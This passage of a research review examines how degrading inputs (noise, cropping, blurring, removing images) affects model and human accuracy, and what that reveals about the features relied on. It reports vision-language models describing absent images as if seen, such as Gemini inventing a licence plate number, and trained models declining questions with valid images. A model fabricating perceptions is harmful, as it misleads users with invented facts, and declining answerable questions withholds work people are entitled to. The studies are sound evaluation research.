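The prompts showed at most ten columns, so when a dataset had more than 50, the model saw less than a fifth of them. It may have had too little information to do the task even without noise, in which case adding noise could not lower its performance. Khomiakov and Frellsen mention the column limit as a possible cause. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) reports that language models also get worse as the number of dimensions in the data increases, but that cannot explain the fall from 45% to 6%, because the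 number of columns shown never exceeded ten.

A model that handles corrupted inputs well can also produce a flat curve. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes small transformers, trained only on clean sequences, that often carried out the right computation on corrupted ones. Their accuracy fell to 50% at a corruption level of 40%. After some further training on moderately corrupted sequences, it fell to 50% only at a level of 90%, with no measurable loss of accuracy on clean sequences. Anyone who took an early decline as a good sign would prefer the model before this training, even though the later version was much more useful on corrupted inputs.

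The study's biggest gap is that it has no independent evidence of which features GPT-5-mini used. Khomiakov and Frellsen compare sensitivity with accuracy and with variation between trials, but they don't include judges known to use the right features or judges known to use shortcuts. Without both groups, nobody can estimate the likelihood ratio of a decline.

They call the results preliminary and concede several of these problems. They say they can identify insensitive tasks but cannot fully explain them, that the results come from one main model, and that adding noise only to numeric columns under-represents tables with many categories. They would also like to let the model decline to answer when unsure, to find out whether it is "confidently uninformed or confidently informed".

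### Related tests on newer judges

GPT-5-mini is now well behind the best models, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with a newer one. But some later work on judges is relevant to the idea.

Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *MAWILE*, built a tool that tests judges with two separate kinds of change. Some changes ought to lower the judge's score, such as adding a requirement to the question that the answer doesn't meet. Others ought to make no difference, such as listing the scoring criteria in another order. They tried three judges, and the more accurate ones noticed more of the real degradations. The results for judging answers to maths problems, using changes written by the language model Kimi K3, were:

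| Judge | Accuracy on unaltered items | Degradations noticed | Verdicts changed by irrelevant edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.0% | 67.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.0% | 54.9% | 0.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90.8% | 9.2% | 3.6% |

This gives some support to the idea that competent judges respond to meaningful damage, though three judges are very few. The best judge here was also the least affected by irrelevant edits, but this did not hold for every task. When the judges graded conversations, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was again the most accurate, yet irrelevant edits changed 12.2% of its verdicts and 2.4% of Gemma's. A single measure of sensitivity would have mixed a strength of DeepSeek's with a weakness. Hassell and colleagues also warn that sensitivity is not the same as correctness, since a judge can be stable under every change they test and still apply the wrong criteria.

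Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, treat sensitivity as a sign that a judge may be wrong. They swap the order in which a panel of language models sees two answers, or alter the scoring instructions, and rate a verdict as riskier if the panel's preference changes. Their risk score combines this with the panel's uncertainty and the mismatch between each judge's confidence and the rest of the panel. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, the panel was wrong on 34% of all items and 19.5% of the half with the lowest risk scores. These figures are for the combined score, so they don't show how much sensitivity contributed.

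There is no real conflict with Khomiakov and Frellsen, because the order of two answers is irrelevant to which is better, while the measurements in a table are the evidence for its label. But random noise doesn't fit neatly into either of MAWILE's categories. It degrades the evidence without changing the correct label, so an ideal judge would keep giving the same answer until the noise destroyed the evidence for it. How early that happens depends on the task, which a test that checks only for a decline ignores.

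The expected result is clearer when the degradation worsens what the model is judging. *LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (2026) uses a language model to score how well another system has outlined power lines in drone photographs. The experimenters degrade each photograph before the other system outlines it, so if the outline gets worse, the score should fall. They check for a steady decline with a rank correlation, which compares the order of the severities with the order of the score drops. With only three severities, random scores would give a perfect correlation one time in six, and even a perfect correlation does not measure how sharp the decline was.

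### Disturbing the model instead of the input

Two other studies seem to link fragility to specialised or difficult tasks. Both provide only indirect evidence, because the experimenters damaged the network itself and left the inputs intact. The results depend on how the network stores what it has learned, and a network that breaks easily after changes to its internal settings may still handle a blurred picture well.

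In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) studied 19 language models using dropout, which switches off a random part of a network's internal signals. Developers normally use dropout only during training, but they left it on during testing, at a rate of 10%. They gave the models the same training on true-or-false questions, then tested each with 100 random patterns of dropout. Ten models did worse than they had without dropout. The largest loss was in roberta-base-squad2, which had already been specialised for answering questions about a passage. Its accuracy fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, about the 50% expected by chance.

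Caiado and Hahsler conclude that specialised models are more fragile, and suspect that specialisation leaves them with finely tuned internal patterns with no backup. The evidence for this is thin. A general-purpose model, albert-base-v2, had the second-largest loss, falling from 64.0% to 48.9%. It and the specialised model with the largest loss both lost all of their above-chance accuracy, and the specialised model lost more points only because it started higher. SciBERT, which Caiado and Hahsler also class as specialised because it was trained on scientific text, was not among the five models with the largest losses.

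They also report that heavy dropout reduced accuracy on factual questions from 80% to 53% on average, but hardly affected commonsense reasoning. They suggest that the models spread reasoning over many redundant pathways. But average accuracy on the reasoning questions was only 50.8% without dropout, about what guessing would give on a test where half the answers were "true". Dropout could therefore hardly lower the average.

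The evidence about difficulty is stronger. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) trained small networks of identical design to tell two kinds of picture apart. Using a standard measure of image similarity, they chose an easy pair of handwritten digits, 0 and 7, and a hard pair, 7 and 9. The networks scored above 98% on both pairs of digits. Without retraining the networks, they then replaced every weight (the strength of a connection) with +1 or −1, according to its sign. The network for the easy pair stayed fairly accurate, while the one for the hard pair fell to chance.

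The same pattern appeared with random noise added to the weights, and again with pictures of clothing. Among the pairs of digits, the change to +1 and −1 barely affected accuracy on 0 and 3 but reduced accuracy on 1 and 7 to around 50%. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the networks for hard pairs used more relevant features than the networks for easy pairs. They had to make a finer distinction, which seems to be enough to make accuracy drop sharply.

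The network had not lost what it had learned, even when its accuracy fell to chance. Replacing the weights with +1 and −1 had given the weakest connections as much influence as the strongest. When Jankowski and colleagues removed the connections that had originally been weakest, the useful ones dominated again and accuracy recovered abruptly.

Difficulty may therefore make the slope either flatter or steeper. Accuracy will stay flat under noise if a task is so hard that the model barely beats guessing, as may have happened with many of the UCI tables. But if the model has mastered a hard task, as with 7 and 9, a small disturbance may ruin its performance. Comparing the slopes of two tasks reveals little about which features the model uses unless the tasks are about equally difficult and the model does about equally well on both.

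## Do people show the same sharp drop, and what does it reveal?

People usually recognise an eagle by the features of eagles. If relying on the right features makes accuracy fall sharply on degraded inputs, human accuracy should fall sharply too. It did in a well-known experiment, although the cause is disputed.

In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) looked for the smallest pieces of a picture that people can still recognise. They began with ten greyscale pictures of different objects, including an eagle, a ship and a pair of glasses. They reduced each picture by 20% in five ways, four by cropping towards a corner and one by lowering the resolution. If at least half of the viewers recognised a reduced version, the experimenters reduced it again in the same five ways. They stopped at a minimal image, a patch that most viewers recognised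 even though most did not recognise any of its five reductions.

About 14,000 people judged 3,553 patches between them online, with no time limit. Each person saw only one patch from each picture and never took part again, so nobody could identify a small patch from having seen a larger one.

People's recognition fell by an average of 57 percentage points between a minimal image and its least recognisable reduction. Another published figure for this "recognition gap" is 71 points, compared with 14 for computer vision systems on the same patches. The 71-point average covers only pairs in which more than 65% of people recognised the minimal image and fewer than 20% recognised the reduction. Selecting pairs this way guarantees a gap of more than 45 points, so 57 seems the better guide to a typical drop.

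Ullman and colleagues concluded that the last reduction had removed features "critical for the task". The same reduction barely affected the computer systems, including a deep neural network, so the researchers also concluded that people use features and processes those systems lacked.

They used minimal images because a whole picture contains redundant features, like the sixteen weak cues in the earlier example. In a minimal image, each remaining feature is essential. The drop therefore identifies a feature people need in that fragment, but they may depend on it much less when they see the whole picture.

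The conclusion about computers is weaker because of a floor effect, since the networks could not recognise people's minimal images in the first place.

### Crops chosen by a machine's responses

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, repeated the search using a network's responses instead of people's. They chose BagNet-33, an image classifier that combines evidence from small patches and can handle images as small as 33 by 33 pixels. At each step they kept the reduction with the highest predicted probability for the correct label, and they stopped when that probability was below 50% for every reduction.

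On these crops, the network's average gap was 0.99, larger than the human gap. The network was thus highly sensitive to small reductions, but different ones from those that affected people. Funke and colleagues also point out that people show only a small gap on crops chosen by a machine. By the original reasoning, this would mean that people lack features critical for recognition, which is plainly too strong a conclusion.

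The later study also measured the gap between the minimal image and its best-recognised reduction, whereas the original study used the worst-recognised one. If 90% of viewers recognise a minimal image and between 20% and 45% recognise its reductions, the gap is 70 points by the original definition and 45 by the new one. The change makes 0.99 a conservative figure.

A more serious problem is that the human gap is a difference between shares of people, while the network's gap is a difference between predicted probabilities. Networks are often overconfident and give probabilities close to 0 or 1. For the picture of glasses, the probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step. We can express each probability *p* as log-odds:

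log-odds = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

The log-odds are 9.2 before the step and −8.5 after it. If we correct for overconfidence by dividing all log-odds by five, every crop stays on the same side of 50%, so the search stops in the same place. But the two probabilities become 0.86 and 0.15, and the gap shrinks to 0.71, which happens to be the published human figure. The factor of five is arbitrary, but the rescaling shows that the size of the gap partly reflects how confident the network is.

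A large gap in human recognition rates partly measures agreement between people. If people relied on different details, they would fail at different crops, and the share recognising the object would decline gradually even if each person's recognition ended abruptly. Ullman and colleagues similarly take the sharp drop as a sign that different people have similar visual representations.

The result for BagNet-33 is also based on only three of the ten original pictures. One fit none of the network's categories, and the network didn't recognise the other six well enough to start the search. But Funke and colleagues also found a large gap on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, where about 60% of the images qualified. Searching many more crops at each step made little difference to the gap.

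### Does the search create the drop?

A search that stops when recognition falls below 50% will always find some drop, but the drop need not be large. If recognition fell from 90% by five points at every reduction, the search would stop when it went from 50% to 45%, a drop of only five points.

Sampling error could make the gap look larger than it is. With 14,000 people each judging up to ten patches, the original experiment collected at most about 39 answers per patch on average. Suppose the true recognition rate was 50% for a patch and all five of its reductions. When the patch passed by luck and all the reductions failed, the average gap to the worst reduction would be about 19 points. This is well short of 57, so most of the human drop is probably real.

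The search has a larger effect on comparisons between observers, because it tests all of them at the crop sizes where one observer fails. Two observers can decline equally sharply, yet each can look insensitive when tested on the other's crops. Suppose that people's recognition falls from 90% to 20% when a crop shrinks from 12 to 10 pixels, and a network's falls by the same amount between 30 and 28 pixels. The network has already failed at 12 pixels, so it shows almost no gap on the crops chosen for people. People still recognise crops of both 30 and 28 pixels, so they show almost no gap on the crops chosen for the network.

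In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) had three networks classify every square region of a given size in 500 ImageNet photographs, rather than following a single path of reductions. They then checked whether moving the square by one pixel, or shrinking its side by two pixels, changed whether the answer was correct. For squares with sides a fifth as long as the picture's shorter side, at least one of these changes altered the result for almost 8% of regions in ResNet, the most fragile network. Under the stricter condition closest to the human definition, where every way of shrinking the region had to change the result, the figure was about 0.4%.

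In a test of 40 pairs of these nearly identical regions, separate groups of 20 people saw each version. People's success rates differed by 14.5% on average, while the networks' confidence differed by 56%.

About half of the changes in the networks' answers were from wrong to right. If a network starts recognising a dog after a thin strip of the picture disappears, that strip can't have contained a detail it needed. So when a single answer changes from right to wrong, it is risky to infer that the network has lost a critical feature. Some of these errors may reflect unstable predictions near a decision boundary.

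Later models have the same weakness. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) found that shifting the view by one pixel significantly changed the internal representation of about 40% of test images in strong image models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash often failed after shifts of a few pixels. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images, changed its answer at least once for about 16–17% of images when the picture was moved. Such shifts remove almost nothing from the image, so the resulting errors are weak evidence about which details the models need.

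### Comparing whole curves

Another way to avoid choosing crops to suit one observer is to degrade the same pictures by varying amounts and compare the full accuracy curves. De Cesarei, Cavicchi and colleagues (2021) did this in *Do Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Use Visual Information Similarly*, testing 14 people and four networks on whether a scene contained an animal or a vehicle.

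They degraded the pictures in three ways. Low-pass filtering blurs the picture by removing fine detail. High-pass filtering removes broad shapes and leaves fine outlines. Phase scrambling keeps the overall amount of coarse and fine structure but moves it out of place. For each curve, they found the severity at which accuracy was 80%.

The two filters are measured in cycles per image, the number of times a light-dark pattern repeats across the picture, so higher numbers mean finer detail. The published thresholds appear to be base-2 logarithms, and the table shows them converted to cycles per image.

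| | People | Four networks | Networks with whitened pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass: finest detail left at 80% accuracy | 11 cycles | 18–35 cycles | 24–83 cycles |
| High-pass: coarsest detail left at 80% accuracy | 65 cycles | 11–14 cycles | 22–38 cycles |
| Phase scrambling at 80% accuracy | 58% | 34–43% | 29–42% |

People tolerated more of all three kinds of degradation than the networks did. The difference was greatest under high-pass filtering, where people could still identify objects from fine outlines alone, but the networks also needed much coarser shapes. Both are relevant to the task, since a cat's silhouette and the outline of its ears both belong to the cat. So the networks' failure at milder degradation doesn't mean they were using irrelevant features.

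Whitening a picture strengthens its fine detail relative to its coarse detail, somewhat as the early stages of human vision are thought to do. When the experimenters whitened the pictures before both training and testing, the networks handled high-pass filtering much better and low-pass filtering somewhat worse. Their thresholds for phase scrambling changed little. So the same network designs failed at quite different severities on the same task, depending on how the experimenters had prepared the pictures.

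De Cesarei and colleagues also checked whether people and networks failed on the same pictures. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time will agree (both right or both wrong) on 68% of pictures by chance, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. At the two harshest levels of blur and phase scrambling, people and networks agreed more often than their accuracy predicted. At one of the milder levels of high-pass filtering, they agreed less often, but this difference disappeared with whitening. The extra agreement suggests that people and networks relied to some extent on the same information left in particular pictures, which comparing thresholds alone could not show.

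These thresholds locate the fall in accuracy but do not measure how abrupt it is. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, studied abruptness in people and 18 networks that sorted degraded pictures into 16 categories. They treated each observer as a communication channel that passes on some information about the true category and loses the rest. The rate–distortion function of information theory describes the trade-off:

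*R*(*D*) = the least information needed to keep the average cost of errors at or below *D*

The researchers inferred the costs from which categories each observer confused, then traced the curve. Its curvature measures how abruptly the trade-off changes, and they use the area under it to measure overall efficiency.

People had smoother trade-offs than most families of networks. The curvature for networks restricted to local features, the family that includes BagNet, was about 29 times the human value. The network in which Funke and colleagues found a gap of 0.99 may therefore be unusually abrupt. Vision transformers, a more recent design, had trade-offs about as smooth as people's.

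This is compatible with people's sharp drop on minimal images because the tests start from different images. A degraded whole picture usually still has several clues to the object, while a minimal image has already lost its spare clues. The same person's accuracy could therefore decline gradually in one test and fall sharply in the other, even if they use the same kinds of features in both.

Caglar and colleagues also examined how far apart the 16 categories were in the internal activity of 15 of the networks. After they controlled for accuracy, this separation correlated with the overall efficiency of the trade-off (0.41) but hardly at all with its curvature, or abruptness (0.04).

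A separate analysis compared these measures with the shape of accuracy curves from 41 systems in 11 experiments. More efficient systems tended to lose accuracy more smoothly. Higher curvature went with more abrupt falls under added noise, but with more gradual falls when the experimenters altered the signal already in the picture. The link with efficiency doesn't show that a system relies on task-relevant features, because a network could separate its categories clearly by using a watermark.

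### Which details had gone?

We can judge whether a lost detail was relevant only by looking at what the reduction removed. Srivastava and colleagues compared where people and networks were fragile in six of the original pictures, and in every picture the overlap was less than 6% of the combined area. People's minimal images centred on meaningful parts, such as the eagle's head and wing, while the networks' fragile regions contained mostly background.

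Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations*, extended this to 36 short kitchen videos filmed from the point of view of the person doing the action. They repeatedly cropped the videos to find the smallest parts in which people could still recognise an action such as pouring or washing. The next crop reduced human recognition by an average of 31 to 43 percentage points, depending on the action. For the video-recognition network Side4Video, the change ranged from a 2-point gain to a 19-point loss.

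This comparison has the problem that Funke and colleagues identified, because people's responses determined the crops, and the experimenters measured the network by its confidence. There is probably a floor effect too. The experimenters chose half of the videos because another network's five best guesses had not included the correct action. For the three actions that occurred only in these hard videos, Side4Video's gap was below half a point.

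The analysis of what the crops removed is more useful. The researchers outlined the hand performing the action, the object it was handling, and the other objects in the scene. When people stopped recognising an action, the crop had removed an average of 24% of the handled object's original visible area. For the network, the average was 14.4% when its answer changed from right to wrong and 13.7% when it stayed correct. The network's failures were more closely associated with losing the surroundings.

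In one video of someone putting an object down, a crop kept most of the hand and the object but removed 96% of the surrounding objects, and the network's prediction changed from "put" to "close". Another crop left only 3% of the object and 0.6% of the hand but most of the surroundings, and the network still predicted "put". These examples suggest that the network often used the kitchen to identify the action, though they were selected, and the average differences in lost surroundings were small.

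Cropping also corrected some of the network's mistakes. It changed the network's answer from wrong to right 257 times, compared with 866 changes from right to wrong. The human experiment could not detect such recoveries because it stopped reducing a clip once people failed, although people rarely recovered in a pilot test.

People's accuracy fell more sharply here, and they were using the more relevant features, as the original claim would predict. But the evidence for relevance came from the outlines of hands and objects. The drop only showed which crop had removed something people needed, and a network that relied on the kitchen sink could show an equally sharp drop when a crop removed the sink.

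## What does it mean when accuracy survives degradation?

Khomiakov and Frellsen defend the converse claim, that a model whose accuracy holds up is probably not using the task's real signal. Their noise-insensitive tables are a poor test of this claim because nobody knows what the model was using in those cases. Other experiments are more informative because the researchers knew exactly what they had removed.

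### Questions about images that nobody supplied

The most severe degradation is to remove the visual input entirely. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 this way on six benchmarks of questions about images or videos, leaving the questions and instructions unchanged. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy with the visual input. The figure ranged from 60 to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on medical ones.

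The models often described the missing pictures as if they could see them. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for the number on a licence plate without attaching a photograph, it answered "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas. They call this a mirage. Across 200 such questions, the models they tested produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

They also trained a small language model (3 billion parameters) that cannot process images, using 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat the leading image models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It can only have learned patterns in the wording of the questions and answer options, so beating the radiologists is not evidence of skill at reading X-rays.

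These results show that a high score on such benchmarks does not depend on the image. This is mainly because of the questions, and on other benchmarks accuracy does fall without the image. In *KMMMU* (2026), a set of Korean exam-style questions, removing the images cut Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 45.2% to 20.4% and GPT-5-mini's from 21.3% to 9.8%. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models lost 34 to 61 points on the basic versions of the questions.

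Asking an existing model the questions without images is the usual way to check a benchmark, but it can miss patterns that a model would learn only from the benchmark itself. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) therefore recommends training a model on the text of some test questions and testing it on the rest. The small X-ray model is an example of how much such training can find.

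### Chance inflates the share that survives

The 70 to 80% in the Mirage study is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them, uncorrected for chance. If a model gets 70% of four-option questions right with images and 50% without, this raw ratio is 71%. Chance-corrected retention, which subtracts the 25% expected from guessing from both scores, is (50 − 25) ÷ (70 − 25), or 56%.

Asadi and colleagues published how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three benchmarks. The table shows the raw ratio, then the ratio corrected for chance, which is taken as 20% for the two five-option benchmarks and 25% for MMMU-Pro, which has four options.

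| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 71% → 57% | 71% → 57% | 47% → 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 67% → 52% | 75% → 64% | 49% → 31% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 63% → 45% | 73% → 57% | 55% → 35% |

The correction lowers the average from 63% to 47%, with a particularly large effect on Gemini 3 Pro, but a lot of accuracy still survives. By these counts, Gemini 3 Pro gained more from the images than it scored without them on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. This conflicts with the paper's statement that every model kept most of its accuracy without images on every benchmark.

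Correcting for chance can also reveal differences between benchmarks with similar raw ratios. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a small model on two sets of visual questions, BLINK and the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. The correction lowered the ratio from 83% to 27% on BLINK and from 85% to 66% on MathVerse. BLINK's questions depended on the images far more than the raw ratio suggested.

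### Do the models ignore images they receive?

In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, Marcus called the Mirage study "damning" and took it as support for long-standing doubts about whether these models can see. Asadi and colleagues, who ran the study, are more careful and write that they "do not claim that models never use images".

Testing a model without images shows how it answers without them, but not how it answers when it has them. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right without images and 70 with them, it may have answered as few as 20 of the same questions correctly both times. Even on those 20, it may have relied on the image when it had one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model ignored the image, so comparing answers with and without it gives only an indirect measure.

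The Mirage study contains good evidence that GPT-5.1 uses images. Asadi and colleagues made "cleaned" benchmarks by deleting every question that any of three models had answered correctly without an image. On the 428 questions left in MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% with the images, far above the 25% expected from fresh guesses. On the cleaned MicroVQA it scored 15.4%, below chance, possibly because it often repeated the wrong answer it had given without the image. So the same model may rely heavily on images in one benchmark and hardly at all in another.

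The cleaning removed about three-quarters of each benchmark, but this overstates how many questions a model can answer from the text. Three models guessing independently at random would remove 49% of five-option questions and 58% of four-option questions.

Giving a model the wrong image is a more direct check than giving it none. *EngIntervene* (2026) gave five models engineering questions with images from other questions of the same type. They scored 3.7 to 20 points lower than with the text alone. If the models had ignored the images, the wrong ones would not have lowered their scores.

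A model that learns a task without images may still use images when tested. Ye and colleagues trained a small model on geometry problems, replacing every diagram with a plain grey rectangle. Its accuracy on new problems with real diagrams rose from 17.5% to 30.0%. When they replaced the test diagrams with grey rectangles too, it scored only 10.4%. The training apparently taught the model something about answering geometry problems, such as how to reason or present an answer, which it combined with its existing ability to read diagrams.

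There is a theoretical reason why some models might learn to ignore images. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores the image. Under the usual training objective, which penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability, the difference between their average losses is

*I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*) = *H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*)

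Here *A* is the answer, *V* the image and *Q* the question, and *H* measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. Suppose the image always determines the answer to a yes-or-no question. If the wording leaves the answer at 50–50, the image removes 1 bit of uncertainty per question. If the wording already makes "yes" 95% likely, the image removes only 0.29 bits, so training rewards the model much less for using it.

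The theorem shows that when the text is informative, training only lightly penalises a model that ignores images. It doesn't show that training will produce such a model. Text also varies greatly in how informative it is. Across the ten kinds of image that Ahmed and colleagues tested, from X-rays to video frames, having the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 points.

Training also partly determines whether a model answers without an image. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline when the image was blank or unrelated to the question. On MMStar, a benchmark not used in the training, the rate of mirages fell from 38% to 5%, while accuracy with the correct images stayed within one point of the original. A developer could therefore remove most of a model's no-image performance with little change to its ordinary score. However, on the researchers' own test, one of the trained models declined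 3.5 to 25% of questions with valid images, depending on the training run.

A model's accuracy without an image also depends on the wording of the prompt, so a comparison needs to use the same instructions throughout. GPT-5.1 did worse on three benchmarks when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. In *Hearsay* (2026), Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94% of its replies about a missing picture of a "skin mole", but refused every time when the phrase was "skin lesion". Carnegie Mellon University describes an analysis of almost 11,700 replies from Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini to medical questions without images, in which the models refused about 82% of the time.

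### When 5% of the pixels are enough

Accuracy can also survive when an experimenter removes nearly all of an image but carefully chooses which pixels to keep. Carter, Jain and colleagues studied networks that sort small photographs into ten categories, such as birds and ships, in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021). They blanked out one pixel at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its original answer, until 5% of the pixels remained, about 51 out of 1,024.

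The three network designs that Carter and colleagues tested lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy when pixels were removed from the images. One scored 92.5% on both the full images and the remaining pixels. Four people classifying the reduced images got only 19.2% right, compared with 10% for guessing. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a network finds strong evidence for a category in a pattern that means nothing to people. In larger photographs, the pixels that were enough for a confident answer were often near the edges. For a picture of a pizza, they were mostly on the plate and the table.

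This gives some support to the idea that surviving accuracy is a warning. But the search kept the pixels that best preserved the network's answer, so it was bound to reduce accuracy much less than ordinary damage would. Masking 95% of the image barely reduced accuracy when the search chose the remaining pixels, but reduced it to 10%, exactly chance, when they were chosen at random.

A set of pixels can also be enough for an answer without being what the network normally relies on. Someone who can recognise a friend by voice alone may still use the friend's face when they can see it. The pixels were specific to each network. One network scored 94.8% on the pixels chosen for it, but a separately trained network of the same design scored 25.8% on those pixels.

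Carter and colleagues argue that the patterns are real features of the dataset, because new networks trained only on the selected pixels did about as well as networks trained on full images. But the search chose those pixels using the first network's answer, which was right more than 92% of the time, so their positions may have given away the label, just as blurring only the egret images would. The positions of randomly chosen pixels can't reveal the label, and new networks trained on a random 5% of pixels still reached 50 to 54% accuracy. So even a random 5% of pixels holds a lot of information about the category, but probably less than the main result suggests.

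### A signal spread through the whole X-ray

Heavily degraded inputs can still contain more than generic patterns or quirks of a dataset. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task that radiologists generally believe to be almost impossible.

The networks' performance was measured by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a model gives a random patient from a group a higher score for belonging to it than a random patient from outside it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and so does always predicting the most common group, even though that can give high accuracy when the group is large. On chest X-rays the networks' AUCs were 0.94 to 0.99, and they stayed above 0.9 on X-rays from other hospitals.

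The researchers then degraded the X-rays in several ways:

| What they did to the X-rays | Result |
|---|---|
| Removed fine detail with a filter | AUC stayed high until the images were very badly degraded |
| Removed broad shapes with a filter | AUC stayed high even when radiologists could not tell that the image was an X-ray |
| Lowered the resolution | AUC above 0.95 at 160 × 160 pixels or more, and still above chance at 4 × 4 |
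| Added noise | AUC 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred them | AUC 0.64–0.72 |
| Kept one-ninth of the image | In most cases, almost the same as with the whole image |

Gichoya and colleagues trained new models on the filtered images and on the single patches, so those results show how much information about race the damaged images still contained, not how accurate the original model was on them. They don't state in the main article whether they also trained new models for noise, blur or low resolution, so the AUCs for those could measure either.

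"Survived" also overstates some of these results, because noise and blur greatly reduced performance. If we take 0.97 as the AUC on clean images, performance above chance fell to about 51 to 64% of its clean level on the noisy images and 30 to 47% on the blurred ones. The finding is still remarkable because any signal remained in such poor images.

The researchers looked for a simple explanation but found none. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together reached about 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, which include bone, left the AUC at 0.95 to 0.96 for Black patients. The researchers concluded that information about race was present in both fine and coarse detail and in most parts of the image. If so, the networks resemble the earlier classifier with sixteen weak, redundant cues.

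The study did not establish what the signal was. It might come from several physical differences between patients, or partly from how hospitals take and process X-rays, although models trained on images from a single hospital or machine also predicted race well. The models' continued accuracy on degraded images does show that the signal is widespread.

The signal is relevant for a model that predicts self-reported race, but it would be a shortcut for a model meant to diagnose disease. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, list features correlated with race among the shortcuts available to medical classifiers. Gichoya and colleagues warn that such a shortcut would be hard to remove by degrading the images.

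### Shuffled words and shuffled letters

With text, it's easier to say what a degradation leaves behind. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell which of five language models had written a passage. The models were 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, and chance accuracy was 20%. The researchers altered the passages in various ways and trained a new classifier on each kind of altered text.

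| What the classifier saw | Accuracy | Chance-corrected retention |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1% | 100% |
| Words in order, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% | 97% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% | 89% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% | 25% |
| Formatting only, such as headings and bullet points | 73.1% | 69% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% | 93% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 49% |

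Shuffling the words destroys grammar and the order of ideas but keeps how often each word occurs. Shuffling the letters destroys the words too. The large difference in accuracy between the two therefore points to word choice. ChatGPT, for example, often wrote "certainly" and "such as", while Claude preferred "according to" and "based on". Letter frequencies were almost identical across the five models. Accuracy on shuffled letters was still nearly twice the chance level, though Sun and colleagues describe it as approaching chance.

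Word choice is enough to identify the author, but other features are too. A Chinese translation contains almost none of the original English words, yet the classifier trained on translations did slightly better than the one trained on shuffled words. A classifier trained on formatting alone reached 73% accuracy. The passages therefore contain several overlapping signals, and because each row of the table comes from a new classifier, the results don't show which of them the original classifier used.

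A model that relies on generic patterns isn't necessarily doing something wrong. The frequency of common words is a legitimate clue when the task is to identify the author, though a film-review classifier that relied on it would deserve suspicion. This clue also seems to hold up in new settings. In a related test with four smaller language models, a classifier trained on responses to one collection of prompts got 90 to 99% right on responses to three other collections.

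### Telling the explanations apart

Accuracy may survive because the model never used the input that the experimenter degraded, because the input contained the signal in many places, or because the model is good at reading a damaged signal. Redundancy, which is a property of the input, overlaps with robustness, which is a property of the model, because a model can become robust by learning to use redundant cues.

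The first step is to compare partial damage to the input with its complete removal. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a particular object is in a photograph. Seven models scored 94 to 98% normally and 50 to 57% without the photograph, so they needed it. With three-quarters of each photograph covered in black, they still scored 76 to 81%, keeping about 59 to 68% of their above-chance accuracy. They couldn't have done this without using the photographs, so the uncovered quarter must have held useful information.

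Accuracy can survive because a model uses a redundant cue that is less relevant than the one the experimenter removed. Lan and colleagues edited photographs to replace the object the question asked about with something unrelated, so the correct answer became "no". The models still answered "yes" 27 to 63% of the time. They probably inferred the object from the rest of the scene, as someone might assume that a picture of a baseball game includes a glove.

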